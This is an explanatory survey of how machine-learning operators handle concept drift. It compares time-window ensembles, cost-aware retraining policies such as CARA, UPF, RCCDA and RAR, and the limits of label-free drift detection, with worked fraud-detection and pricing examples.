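Tabular foundation models learn a new task from labelled rows in their input, so an operator can adapt one by replacing the rows, without changing its weights. Askari and colleagues tested one such model, TabPFN v2, by giving it the past jobs most similar to each new job. It was within 20% of the measured speed in 79.1% of its predictions, compared with 83.3% for Meta's trained model on the same day. TabPFN also needed a graphics processor and had to search for similar jobs before every prediction.

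The comparison may understate what TabPFN can do, because TabPFN received only the "baseline features". If these were the inputs to Meta's first trained model, the fairer comparison is with that model's 72.3%, since most of the later improvement to 83.3% came from added inputs. The test also covers only one day, and Askari and colleagues treat differences of one or two points as inconclusive. The test does not show how TabPFN with fresh rows would compare with a trained model that had gone months without an update.

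The window trade-off applies to these rows too. With only a few recent rows, the model's predictions are noisy, while older rows may reflect a relationship that no longer holds. A search for the most similar cases can return outdated ones unless it also accounts for their age. The rows also need labels, so the bank's newest rows would be weeks old, as they would be for a full retrain.

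## The case for combining models trained on different time windows

Nobody knows the speed of drift in advance, and a training window based on a wrong guess can multiply the error. A time-window ensemble avoids having to choose a single window by keeping several models, called members, trained on different windows and weighting each by its recent performance.

Sometimes no single window works. *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with three successive batches of data. The first and third follow a similar pattern, and the second contradicts both. A model trained only on the third batch has too little data. Extending the window to the second batch adds conflicting examples, and extending it further to the first doesn't remove them. The best training set is the first batch plus the third, which no window of consecutive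 data can provide. An ensemble can approximate this by giving the second batch's model little weight.

The same reasoning applies to recurring drift. If the bank still has last December's model when the holiday fraud pattern returns, it can raise that model's weight instead of learning the pattern again.

### Replacing the weakest member

*A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification* (Street and Kim, 2001) describes an ensemble of up to a fixed number of decision trees, each with one vote. According to a tutorial by Boracchi and Ditzler, SEA trains a tree on each new batch, then tests the tree from the previous batch on the new data. If the ensemble has room, the previous tree joins it. Otherwise, the previous tree replaces the least accurate member, provided it does better than that member on the new batch. SEA tests each tree one batch late because testing it on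 its own training data would overstate its accuracy.

Street and Kim report that SEA was as accurate as a single tree built on all the data, needed roughly constant memory and adjusted quickly to drift. But its trees have equal votes, which is a weakness after a sudden change. If an ensemble has 25 trees and the relationship between inputs and labels reverses, the outdated trees remain the majority until SEA has replaced 13 of them, which takes at least 13 batches.

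### Weighting members by recent error

The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE), which Wang and colleagues proposed, can silence outdated members after one batch. It trains a new model on each batch and scores every member on that batch by its mean squared error (MSE). The error on one case is (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the member gave to the true outcome. The weight of member i is

wᵢ = MSEᵣ − MSEᵢ

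where MSEᵣ is the error of a model that guesses according to how common each outcome is. With two equally common outcomes, MSEᵣ is 0.25. AWE drops any member that does no better than guessing and keeps at most K of the rest, choosing those with the highest weights.

Suppose an electricity trader predicts whether the price will be above or below its recent average, and the two outcomes are equally common. The trader trains one model a month. By March the market has moved away from its January pattern, but it returns to that pattern in April.

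| Model | Error on March batch | Weight | Share of vote | Error on April batch | Weight | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.20 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 40% |
| February | 0.12 | 0.13 | 37% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18% |
| March | 0.08 | 0.17 | 49% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 9% |
| April | | | | 0.10 | 0.15 | 33% |

The newest model's error is estimated by cross-validation within its own batch. If the January, February, March and April models estimate the chance of a high price in some hour at 80%, 50%, 30% and 75%, the ensemble's estimate is 45% with the March weights and 69% with the April weights.

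The January model regains its vote only after the April batch is complete and labelled, so the trader uses the March weights throughout April. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but give each new model less data. In tests on artificial data, Wang and colleagues found that the ensemble's error rose when batches were too small and when they were so large that drift happened inside them.

The example also depends on AWE keeping the January model until April. If its error in March had been 0.26 instead of 0.20, AWE would have deleted it as worse than guessing. A small K can also cause a model to be deleted. With K = 3, the trader loses the March model in April and cannot bring it back if the market returns to its March pattern in May.

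The bank also has a problem with the scale of the errors. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, guessing has an error of only 0.0099, so the weights depend on tiny differences. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each fraud model by how much money it would have saved in the latest batch, compared with a random model. The savings are the amount of fraud caught minus $90 for each investigation.

"Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams Using Ensemble Classifiers" (Wang et al., 2003) proves that an ensemble of models, each trained on one of the last k batches, has no more error than a single model trained on all k batches together, if each member's weight is inversely proportional to its expected error. The proof assumes that members make independent errors, which is doubtful under drift because models from neighbouring months are likely to be out of date in the same direction. The theorem also doesn't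 show that the ensemble beats a single model trained on fewer than k batches. If the newest batch contradicts all the earlier ones, a model trained on that batch alone may do better.

### Keeping old models in reserve

Learn++.NSE, which Elwell and Polikar published in 2011, deletes nothing in its basic form. It adds a model for each batch and scores all the models on the new data, counting an example more heavily if the ensemble as a whole got it wrong. A member with a steady error rate ε gets a voting weight of

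ln((1 − ε) / ε)

An ensemble member with an error rate of 10% gets a weight of 2.2, one with a rate of 30% gets 0.85, and one with a rate of 50% or more gets zero. A member with zero weight stays in storage and can vote again if it becomes accurate.

Boracchi and Ditzler explain that the score is an average over past batches, with recent batches weighted more heavily. One unusual batch therefore has less influence than in AWE, but an old model takes longer to regain its vote when a pattern returns.

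Storage grows without limit if a system keeps every model it trains. A bank that trains monthly adds twelve models a year, but one that trains hourly adds 8,760 and has to score all of them on every new batch. *A Broad Ensemble Learning System for Drifting Stream Classification* (Bakhshi, Ghahramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise in which members that become inaccurate move from the ensemble to a pool and return if their accuracy recovers. The system limits the number of stored members because an ensemble that keeps growing can become too slow to process new data.

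### Members that continue to learn

The members in the designs above are frozen once trained. In Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM), which Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, tested in detail, every member learns from every new example. For each example, the algorithm does the following:

1. Each member predicts, and the class with the most total weight becomes the ensemble's prediction.
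2. Each member that was wrong has its weight halved.
3. The algorithm rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then removes members with a weight below 0.01.
4. If the ensemble was wrong, the algorithm adds an untrained member with a weight of 1.
5. All members train on the example.

The members' training periods start at different times but all run up to the present. A member added after a sudden change learns only from examples of the new relationship, so it soon makes fewer mistakes than the older members and outvotes them. If each mistake halves a member's weight, and members are removed when their weight falls below 0.01 of the best member's, a member is removed once it has made seven more mistakes than the best one, because its relative weight is then 1/128.

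In exchange, DWM loses the main advantage of combining models from different time windows when drift recurs. By April, a member that started training in January has also trained on data from February and March, so the ensemble no longer contains a model trained only on January data.

Noise also makes the ensemble grow. If 10% of outcomes are unpredictable, the ensemble is wrong at least 10% of the time and adds about 1,000 members over 10,000 examples. Kolter and Maloof let the user restrict steps 2 to 4 to every p-th example. With p = 50, the algorithm would add about 20 members over the same examples. The rule also works poorly for fraud detection because it treats all mistakes alike. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that never flags a payment is right 99% of the time, so it would rarely lose weight.

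One test of dynamic weighted majority (DWM) used an artificial stream of 120 examples in which the rule changed after every 40. By the end of each stretch, DWM was almost as accurate as a learner that started afresh at each change, which in practice would require knowing when the changes happen. On 26 datasets without drift, DWM did about as well overall as a single learner.

### A detector in each tree

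Adaptive Random Forest (ARF), published in 2017, combines an ensemble with triggered adaptation. Its members are Hoeffding trees that learn from each new example. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each tree on each example a random number of times, six on average, and limits each split to a random subset of the inputs.

Every tree has its own drift detector, usually ADWIN, with two levels of sensitivity. If the detector gives a warning, the forest starts growing a replacement tree that learns from new examples but doesn't vote. If the detector then confirms drift, the new tree replaces the old one. Trees with better recent accuracy get more weight.

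This design makes a reset less disruptive because the replacement has been learning since the warning and the rest of the forest continues to vote. A false alarm also does less harm because it replaces one tree instead of the whole model. The detectors still have to wait for labels.

Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble based on Region Drift Disagreement for Concept Drift Adaptation*, use the uncertainty about whether drift has happened by giving each ensemble member different settings for detecting change. Some members then adapt to a suspected drift while others continue as before, and the members that disagree most about the drift vote on the prediction.

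They also cite earlier experiments in which ensembles of similar members had lower errors than ensembles of very different members before a drift, but higher errors just after it. The variety did not speed up recovery in the long run. Another method that Boracchi and Ditzler describe keeps one ensemble of each kind and switches to the more varied one when a detector finds drift.

### A guarantee for tracking the best member

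Weighting by recent performance has a mathematical guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose n members each give a probability for every outcome. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. After each outcome, the fixed-share algorithm updates the weights in two steps:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(−lossᵢ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

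wᵢ ← (1 − α) × wᵢ + α/n

The first step moves weight towards members that predicted well. The second takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the n members, so that no member's weight falls below α/n.

That minimum weight lets an older model recover faster when an old pattern returns. Suppose the January model's loss per payment is 0.01 higher than the March model's for 5,000 payments, and 0.01 lower after that. With the first step alone, the January model's weight falls to e⁻⁵⁰ times the March model's, and it needs another 5,000 payments to catch up. With twelve members and α = 0.0004, its weight never falls below 1/30,000, so it catches up after at most about 1,030 payments.

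Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared such an algorithm with an ideal competitor that knows the future. The competitor divides the sequence into k + 1 segments and uses the best member in each. Over T outcomes, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the competitor's by at most

O(k log n + k log(T/k))

The first term accounts for not knowing which member is best in each segment, and the second accounts for not knowing when the best member changes. The extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of members, so adding models to the ensemble reduces accuracy only slightly. Herbster and Warmuth show that T can be replaced by the competitor's total loss when the loss on each prediction is at most 1, so the bound no longer depends on the length of the sequence.

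Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, give a version with constants. For log loss, the extra loss is at most

(k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

With twelve members, 10,000 labelled payments, four switches and α = 0.0004, this comes to about 48. A model that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud, when 1% are fraudulent, has a total log loss of about 560, so the ensemble's extra loss from not knowing the future is less than a tenth of that.

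Bousquet and Warmuth also study the case in which the best member alternates among a small group, as with recurring drift. Their method returns some weight to members that did well in the past. With 100 members, 20 switches and only three members that are ever best, their bound saves about 62 units of loss on identifying the right members. But it counts twice the loss from locating the switches, which adds more than 120 units over 10,000 outcomes. In this example, the method gives a net saving only if it does better than its bound, and the bound itself improves only with thousands of members.

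These guarantees compare the ensemble with its own members. If fraudsters invent a method that is absent from every member's training data, even the best member may perform poorly, and an ensemble that nearly matches it may not be useful.

The standard guarantee has a subtler limit when members continue to learn. In *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) point out that the guarantee uses each member's actual predictions, made after learning from all the data so far. A member trained only on the current segment could be far better. To compete with that, the system could start a fresh copy of every member at every possible start of a segment, but the computing time would grow with the square of the number of examples. Koolen and van Erven avoid this extra computation for members that can be written as hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved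 state changes step by step and determines the predictions.

AddExp, presented in *Using additive expert ensembles to cope with concept drift* (Kolter and Maloof, 2005), is another algorithm for ensembles whose members learn. It gives each new member a fixed fraction of the ensemble's total weight, whereas DWM gives it a weight of 1. This let Kolter and Maloof prove limits on the number of the ensemble's mistakes relative to how a real learner performs over any stretch of the data.

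### The cost of running many models

An ensemble of ten models takes roughly ten times as much computing per prediction as a single model, which matters for a bank that must approve a payment in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues reduced the computing by running the models in order of weight and stopping early. If investigating a $900 payment costs $90, the bank should investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds 10%, so it makes the same decision at 20% as at 40%. Once the models run so far put the chance clearly above or below 10%, the rest are unlikely to change the decision.

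On real card payments, this reduced the average number of models consulted from 32 to 6.8. The net benefit, meaning fraud recovered minus the cost of investigations, fell by only 0.1%, from $812,732 to $811,838. The bank still has to store all 32 models.

Bakhshi and colleagues reduce computation in another way. The models in their ensemble share the neural-network layers that turn raw inputs into features and differ only in the final layer. They report an overall improvement of 13.28% in average accuracy over nine other methods on 20 datasets.

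Training an ensemble can take less computation than training a single model. A bank with a twelve-month window refits its model on a year of payments each month, whereas AWE trains a new model on only the latest month and then scores the older members.

Outdated members can also reduce accuracy. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble gives each member a weight of roughly 1/MSE, which never reaches zero. In the trader's example, the March weights would be 5, 8.3 and 12.5. If the ensemble also contained nine members with the error of a random guess, each would have a weight of 4, and together they would have 58% of the vote. AWE would give them a weight of zero. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble limits the problem by keeping only a fixed number of members and continuing to train the accurate ones.

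Even AWE benefits from a limit on the number of models it uses. With 256 fraud models, Wang and colleagues found that using only the best few did better than using all of them in almost every case. The exception was using just the best one.

### Weights need recent labels

Every weighting rule above requires recent performance data for each member. Krawczyk, Minku and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble learning for data stream analysis*, note that a lender often waits two or three years to learn whether a loan was good. If it weights its models by their latest known results, it favors the models that were best for the economy two or three years ago. Boracchi and Ditzler recommend weighted voting only where there is a reliable estimate of each member's error.

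They give a bound that shows what an operator can and cannot estimate without new labels. The ensemble's expected loss today is at most a weighted sum over its members, and each member contributes three amounts:

- its loss on the data from its own period
- the disagreement between the correct labels in that period and today
- half the difference between the mix of inputs then and now

The operator can calculate the first from old data and estimate the third from today's unlabelled inputs, but needs today's labels to measure the second. A bank could therefore favour models trained on periods when customers' payments looked like today's. This would help with input shift but not with concept drift that leaves the mix of payments unchanged.

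### How much of the gain comes from handling drift

An ensemble can beat a single model even without drift, because averaging reduces random errors. Wang and colleagues compared eight-member ensembles with single models trained on windows of up to eight batches. Their artificial stream had 5% of its labels flipped, so the lowest possible error was about 5%. They also used fraud data covering five million card payments over a year.

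| Test | Newest batch only | Best single window | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial stream, decision trees: error | 18.8% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Artificial stream, naive Bayes: error | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Card fraud: net benefit | $203,211 | $215,692 | $289,129 |

The decision trees gained a lot and naive Bayes very little under the same drift. A decision tree can change greatly with small changes in its training data, so averaging helps it more, and much of the trees' gain probably came from averaging. A fairer comparison would include an ensemble trained entirely on the best single window, which the study did not test. The 34% gain in the fraud test is impressive, but much of it may also have come from averaging. Kolter and Maloof point out that the evaluation did not track performance over time as the relationship changed.

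More recent results are mixed. In Khan and Sadaoui's 2026 comparison, the Accuracy Updated Ensemble did well on both real datasets, with an AUROC of 0.89 on electricity prices and 0.87 on network intrusions. The best single Hoeffding trees reached 0.75 and 0.78. Adaptive Random Forest (ARF), also an ensemble, scored 0.82 on electricity prices but only 0.63 on intrusions.

AWE did no better than the best single trees on either dataset, possibly because the study used a small window. If AWE trained each member on only 50 examples, every member would have been weak, whereas the Accuracy Updated Ensemble continues to train its best members as data arrive. AWE's members, which are not updated after training, might have done better with larger batches.

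## The case for updating only when the gain exceeds the cost

Drift detectors, nightly retrains and time-window ensembles are all ways of keeping predictions accurate. Supporters of cost-aware updating argue that an operator should update a model only when the update will save more than it costs. Knowing whether the data has changed is not enough to decide this. A detector can find a real change that affects too few decisions to justify a retrain. An update can also be worthwhile when nothing has changed, because a model trained on more data usually makes fewer mistakes.

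In retail forecasting, for example, Zanotti estimates that weekly retraining would cost a retailer of Walmart's size about $500,000 more than no retraining. Whether slightly better forecasts are worth that much depends on what forecast errors cost the retailer, which drift detectors don't measure.

### Treating an update as an investment

*Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) compares updating a model to buying a financial asset, which makes sense only if the expected return is high enough. In the paper's example, a model in a chemical plant estimates product quality from sensor readings that arrive every second. An algorithm that learned from every reading would update itself about 30 million times a year, while changes that call for an update, such as a new supplier or a replaced sensor, may happen about once a year.

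They measure the gain from an update by keeping the old model running beside the new one until the next update:

gain = Σ (loss of the old model − loss of the new model), summed over all cases until the next update

The cost has four parts: computing, late or missing predictions while the model updates, labels, and moving data. Even when no update happens, an adaptable system needs memory for stored examples and computing for its drift detector. For some models that learn in small steps, Žliobaitė and colleagues expect the detector to use more computing than the updates. When a model is retrained from scratch, the detector usually uses less computing than the retraining.

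Return on investment, the gain divided by the cost, can mislead an operator choosing between two updates. An update that costs $20 and saves $100 returns five times its cost, while one that costs $2,000 and saves $6,000 returns only three times. But the second update leaves the operator $4,000 better off, compared with $80 for the first.

The operator also learns the gain only after paying for the update and waiting for the labels. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest tracking the trend in returns and updating less often if they fall. But to decide on the next update, the operator needs to forecast its gain. The simplest forecast is that the model will lose accuracy at a constant rate.

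### The best interval under steady decay

Suppose a model makes n predictions a day, each error costs c, and each retrain costs C. Call the gap between the model's error rate and that of a freshly trained model its excess error. If the excess error starts at zero and grows by a per day, it averages aT/2 over an interval of T days. The total cost per day is then

cost per day = C/T + c × n × a × T/2

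A longer interval spreads the price of the retrain over more days but leaves an older model in service. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + c × n × a/2, equals zero:

T = √( 2C / (c × n × a) )

Suppose a retrain costs $2,000 including staff time, an error costs $1, the model makes 10,000 predictions a day, and its excess error grows by 0.05 percentage points a day (a = 0.0005). Then the retraining interval T is √800, or about 28 days. If automation cuts the price of a retrain to $20, T falls to √8, or about 2.8 days.

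| Time between retrains | Cost per day if a retrain costs $2,000 | Cost per day if a retrain costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,003 | $23 |
| 3 days | $674 | $14 |
| 7 days | $303 | $20 |
| 28 days | $141 | $71 |
| 90 days | $247 | $225 |
| 365 days | $918 | $913 |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the daily cost by only 25%. Because a, the speed of decay, is under a square root, an operator has to misjudge it by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off.

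At the best retraining interval, the excess errors since the last retrain have cost as much as a retrain. An operator could therefore add up the cost of excess errors and retrain when the total reaches C. But measuring the excess requires a fresh model for comparison, and training one is the expense the operator hopes to avoid.

The formula assumes that decay is steady, which may be roughly true when a machine wears out slowly. After a sudden change such as a data breach, the best time to retrain is as soon as enough new labels exist, regardless of the schedule.

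It also assumes that retraining removes all of the growth in error. If half of that growth comes from a period that is harder for any model to predict, only the other half belongs in a, and the best interval rises from 28 to 40 days.

The third assumption is that a new model goes into service immediately, with up-to-date labels. Under steady decay, late labels add the same error however often the operator retrains, so the best interval stays the same. But in the example, labels that are always 30 days old add $150 a day, more than the whole minimum cost of $141. Delay matters more when drift comes in jumps, since the data may change again before the new model is in service. *When to Retrain* includes such delays when it compares policies under fixed retraining budgets.

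### Estimating the cost of an outdated model

The Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) replaces the assumption of steady decay with an estimate from recent data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, motivate it with the example of an estate agency that predicts house prices. If new sales show that prices of studio flats have changed, but customers ask only about mansions, retraining will hardly improve the predictions customers see. Most drift detectors would raise an alarm anyway, because they use only the labelled data, not the cases the model will have to predict.

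CARA therefore weights each error by its relevance. For each new case, it takes the model's errors on recent labelled examples and gives more weight to examples that resemble the case:

staleness of one case = average of (similarity to the example × error on the example)

It adds this up over all new cases, then subtracts the same sum computed on the model's training data. The subtraction matters when customers start asking about houses whose prices were always hard to predict. The model's errors rise, but a new model would make the same errors, so retraining would not help.

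The operator states the price of a retrain in the same units as the errors. For example, five seconds of training might be worth 150 wrong predictions. CARA has three versions of its decision rule:

- retrain when the current staleness exceeds a threshold
- retrain when the staleness accumulated since the last retrain exceeds a threshold
- retrain at a fixed interval

For each version, the algorithm searches past data for the threshold or interval that would have cost least, then applies it to new data. The accumulating version resembles the rule derived above, in which accumulated losses trigger retraining.

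Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on three kinds of synthetic data stream and three real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays and forest cover). They split each real dataset into 100 batches and used the first 25 to choose the settings. The table compares the simple threshold version of CARA with retraining after ADWIN alarms, averaged over a range of retraining costs. The extra cost is measured against the lowest-cost retraining schedule in hindsight.

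| Dataset | Extra cost: CARA | Extra cost: ADWIN | Accuracy: CARA | Accuracy: ADWIN | Retrains: CARA | Retrains: ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8% | 286% | 68% | 72% | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| Flight delays | 6% | 86% | 60% | 62% | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| Forest cover | 26% | 74% | 66% | 80% | 16.6 | 43.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, CARA is more accurate than drift detectors, but these averages show the opposite. CARA saves money by accepting more errors, which is reasonable when retraining is expensive. The size of the saving is less certain, because the cost in this comparison includes CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of the errors the models went on to make. The comparison therefore scores the methods on the quantity that CARA minimises.

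A rule that needs no tuning did almost as well on the real data, with extra costs of 11%, 9% and 26%. It retrains when the staleness of the current batch alone exceeds the cost of a retrain. Under steady decay it would perform badly. In the $2,000 example with daily batches, it would wait 400 days for a single day's losses to reach $2,000. Its good results suggest that staleness in these datasets rose in jumps or that each batch was large relative to the cost of a retrain.

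CARA needs labels for recent examples but not for new cases, so a bank using it would still learn about a new kind of fraud weeks late.

### Forecasting the errors of future models

CARA looks at how outdated the current model is now. The gain from a retrain also depends on how long the new model will stay accurate and whether the operator will soon retrain again. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore define the cost over a whole period of service:

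total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. In the $2,000 example with one-day periods, getting every prediction wrong for a day would cost $10,000, so α is 0.2.

They prove that the cheapest schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrains, where L is the largest difference in error between models trained in successive periods and tested on the same data. With α = 0.2 and L = 0.0005, the square root is 20, so a model in service for 20 days or less should never be retrained. The limit is loose. Under steady decay, the best single retrain comes halfway through the model's service, and it repays its $2,000 only if the service lasts at least 40 days. For a full year, the limit allows 345 retrains, while the interval formula gives about 13.

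The practical method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), learns from a handful of earlier models:

1. Measure the error of each earlier model on the data from each later period.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts these errors from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and statistics on how much the data shifted.
3. Use the regression to forecast the errors of the current model and of models that do not exist yet, with a range of uncertainty for each.
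4. Add the price of retraining, and compare the 95th percentile of the total cost if the operator retrains now with the same figure if the operator waits. Retrain if the first is lower.

Comparing 95th percentiles means judging each choice by how high its cost could plausibly be. In a separate test, a version that ignored this uncertainty did worse.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on two artificial datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews and wildlife photographs. Over the range of retraining costs at which retraining could make sense, UPF had the lowest average cost on six datasets. CARA's average cost was slightly lower on flight delays, although the paper's abstract describes UPF as consistently better on all seven. Some of UPF's gains were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on fake reviews, while its gain on wildlife photographs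 was about 18%.

The electricity results show how the methods respond to price.

| Method | Retrains when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrains when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN alarms | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because cost is not an input to a drift detector. UPF nearly matched the ideal schedule when the cost was high, but retrained less than half as often as it should have when the cost was low. The totals imply that each trial covered only about eight periods, so it tested only a few retraining decisions, not years of operation.

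An operator may find it hard to estimate α, since it requires a price for each kind of error. Regol and colleagues report that a wrong value did not significantly worsen UPF's results. The interval formula also dampens errors in the price ratio, because the ratio appears under a square root.

### Staying within a budget

Sometimes an operator cannot measure errors and computing in the same units but has a fixed budget. A phone, for instance, may be able to use only a limited amount of battery power for training. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for such cases, which updates the model when the estimated gain, multiplied by a weight V, exceeds a threshold that rises with the resources already used.

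The rule keeps a running debt that never falls below zero. Each update adds its cost to the debt, and each time step subtracts the average cost per step that the budget allows. If an update costs 1 and the budget allows an average of 0.1 per step, the expected gain must exceed a threshold equal to the debt plus 0.4. The first update raises the debt to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.3. Both then fall by 0.1 per step, so the threshold is back at 0.4 after nine steps. Soon after an update, the model therefore updates again only if the expected gain is unusually large.

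The exact gain depends on future data, so the experiments substitute a sum of two amounts with adjustable weights. The first is how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far, and the second is how much the loss has risen since the previous step. This resembles drift detection because a rising loss triggers the update, but the size of the rise needed depends on what the operator has already spent.

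Piaseczny and colleagues simulated drift by replacing the model's data with images of another type, such as cartoons in place of photographs. They used three image datasets and one text dataset, and ran each test for 250 steps with updates allowed in 10% of them. When new types arrived in sudden bursts, RCCDA averaged 72.8% accuracy on one image dataset, compared with 67.4% for the best competing rule, which also had a budget, and 65.1% for updates at equal intervals. When the types changed slowly, the competing rule came within 0.3 points of RCCDA. On a dataset of digits, RCCDA led by 5.7 points with bursts and 1.3 points with slow change.

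Results varied by several points between runs, so the small differences mean little. The pattern still makes sense, because if a model loses accuracy steadily, any evenly spaced schedule with the same number of updates does about equally well. Carefully timing updates can help only when change is uneven.

The proof that RCCDA keeps to its budget in the long run assumes a perfect estimate of the gain, and the substitute is imperfect. In the experiments, the update rate still settled near 10%. The rule also needs the current loss at every step, so the bank would have to wait for labels before using it. Piaseczny and colleagues say it suits drift that does not repeat in cycles, because it adapts to the present and does not try to preserve older knowledge.

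### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that RCCDA decides only when to retrain. The same is true of a 2025 method by Beytur and others, which allocates resources for training and deployment under sudden drift. Operators can also ask a person to investigate while the old model stays in service, or undo an update that made things worse, as may happen when corrupted data caused the apparent drift.

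Their system, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), chooses among four actions: continue, retrain, alert and roll back. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

- a drift detector has raised an alarm
- true outcomes are available for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 examples
- the model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, 5 percentage points in the main experiments

If a detector raises an alarm but one of the other conditions fails, the system sends an alert and keeps the old model. A smaller drop in accuracy can also prompt an alert.

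Each new model then goes through a trial release. It first handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have labels, then every case until another 600 have labels. Meanwhile, the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the inputs look corrupted. The new model becomes permanent only if, on the cases where the two disagreed, it was right more often than the old one by a margin the researchers set.

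With this caution and labels arriving 800 examples late, the full cycle takes about 6,390 examples from the start of drift. If the relationship changes again before then, the new model will be ready too late.

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. They express the cost of a retrain as a number of errors, ρ, which in the earlier example is 2,000 for a $2,000 retrain and 20 for a $20 one. An alert costs 5% of a retrain and a rollback 20%. They compared RAR with six baselines: no response, retraining every 2,700 examples, retraining after every ADWIN alarm, alerts only, ADWIN-triggered retraining with a trial release, and ADWIN-triggered retraining with a cost test. Eight of the 13 streams were real, and the researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data.

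RAR did not win overall. When one retrain counted as one error, periodic or detector-triggered retraining scored highest on every stream, though on a stream without drift, detector-triggered retraining only tied with never retraining. Across the streams, periodic retraining had an average rank of 1.8 among the six policies that ignore retraining cost, compared with 2.2 for detector-triggered retraining and 3.7 for RAR. When a retrain counted as 200 errors, RAR ranked 3.0, ahead of detector-triggered retraining at 3.2 and periodic retraining at 4.0. None of RAR's differences in rank was statistically significant.

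At higher prices, RAR beat periodic retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no response together on four streams, but only within a limited range of prices.

| Stream | Range of ρ in which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted data followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover, original data | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradually added label errors | 162 to 1,984 |
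| Electricity prices, with labels reversed at one moment | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining was cheap enough that doing it often worked better than doing it cautiously. Above each range, any retraining cost more than it saved, so it was best not to retrain. The $20 retrain falls below all four ranges and the $2,000 retrain above them. The limits depend on how many predictions a system makes after each change, so another operator could not reuse them. The four streams come from only two datasets, and the researchers added drift to three of the streams, so the results are modest evidence for RAR in general.

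RAR's own rules ignore the price of a retrain, so the study tests the central claim of the cost-aware view mainly through one of its baselines. That baseline retrains after an ADWIN alarm only if

drop in accuracy × expected number of predictions until the next alarm ≥ ρ

If accuracy has fallen by 5 points and alarms usually come 10,000 predictions apart, a retrain should prevent about 500 errors, so the system retrains if ρ is 500 or less. For values of ρ up to 10 errors, this test beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At 1,000 errors it still beat RAR on seven, but on the two forest-cover streams it almost stopped retraining, and its accuracy fell to 42.5% on the original data and 25.4% on the version with added label errors.

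The baseline fails because of how it estimates the gain from retraining. It assumes that the benefit lasts only until the next alarm. When a model isn't retrained, its errors can set off more alarms, which shortens the expected interval between alarms and further lowers the estimated gain. A model can then stay in service long after its accumulated errors have cost more than replacing it would have.

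## Can a detector tell that the relationship has changed?

The value of triggered adaptation, and of several of the cost-aware policies, depends on what the operator can infer from an alarm or the lack of one.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

Suppose half of a bank's payments come from new devices, and its model has learned that all of these are fraudulent and all other payments are honest. This rule might continue to hold, or it might reverse on 1 June, so that payments from new devices become honest and all others fraudulent. The payments would have the same amounts, times and devices in both cases.

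From 1 June the model is always right in the stable world and always wrong in the reversed one. A detector without labels receives the same data in both, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either, even if it uses random numbers. Giving it the model's scores doesn't change this, because the model computes them from the same inputs. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the reversal.

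More generally, for any detector without labels,

P(alarm if the relationship changed) − P(alarm if it did not) ≤ δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the inputs in the two cases, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a bound of this kind for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own errors. The distance covers the whole batch of inputs taken together. If each payment looks ordinary but near-identical payments start to arrive in clusters, δ is above zero and a detector has something to work with.

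Sanderink also tested the bound on images. Pooled error estimates separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.955, but when the images stayed the same and only their labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, pure concept drift likewise left every label-free measure unchanged. Both null results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the experiments worked as intended.

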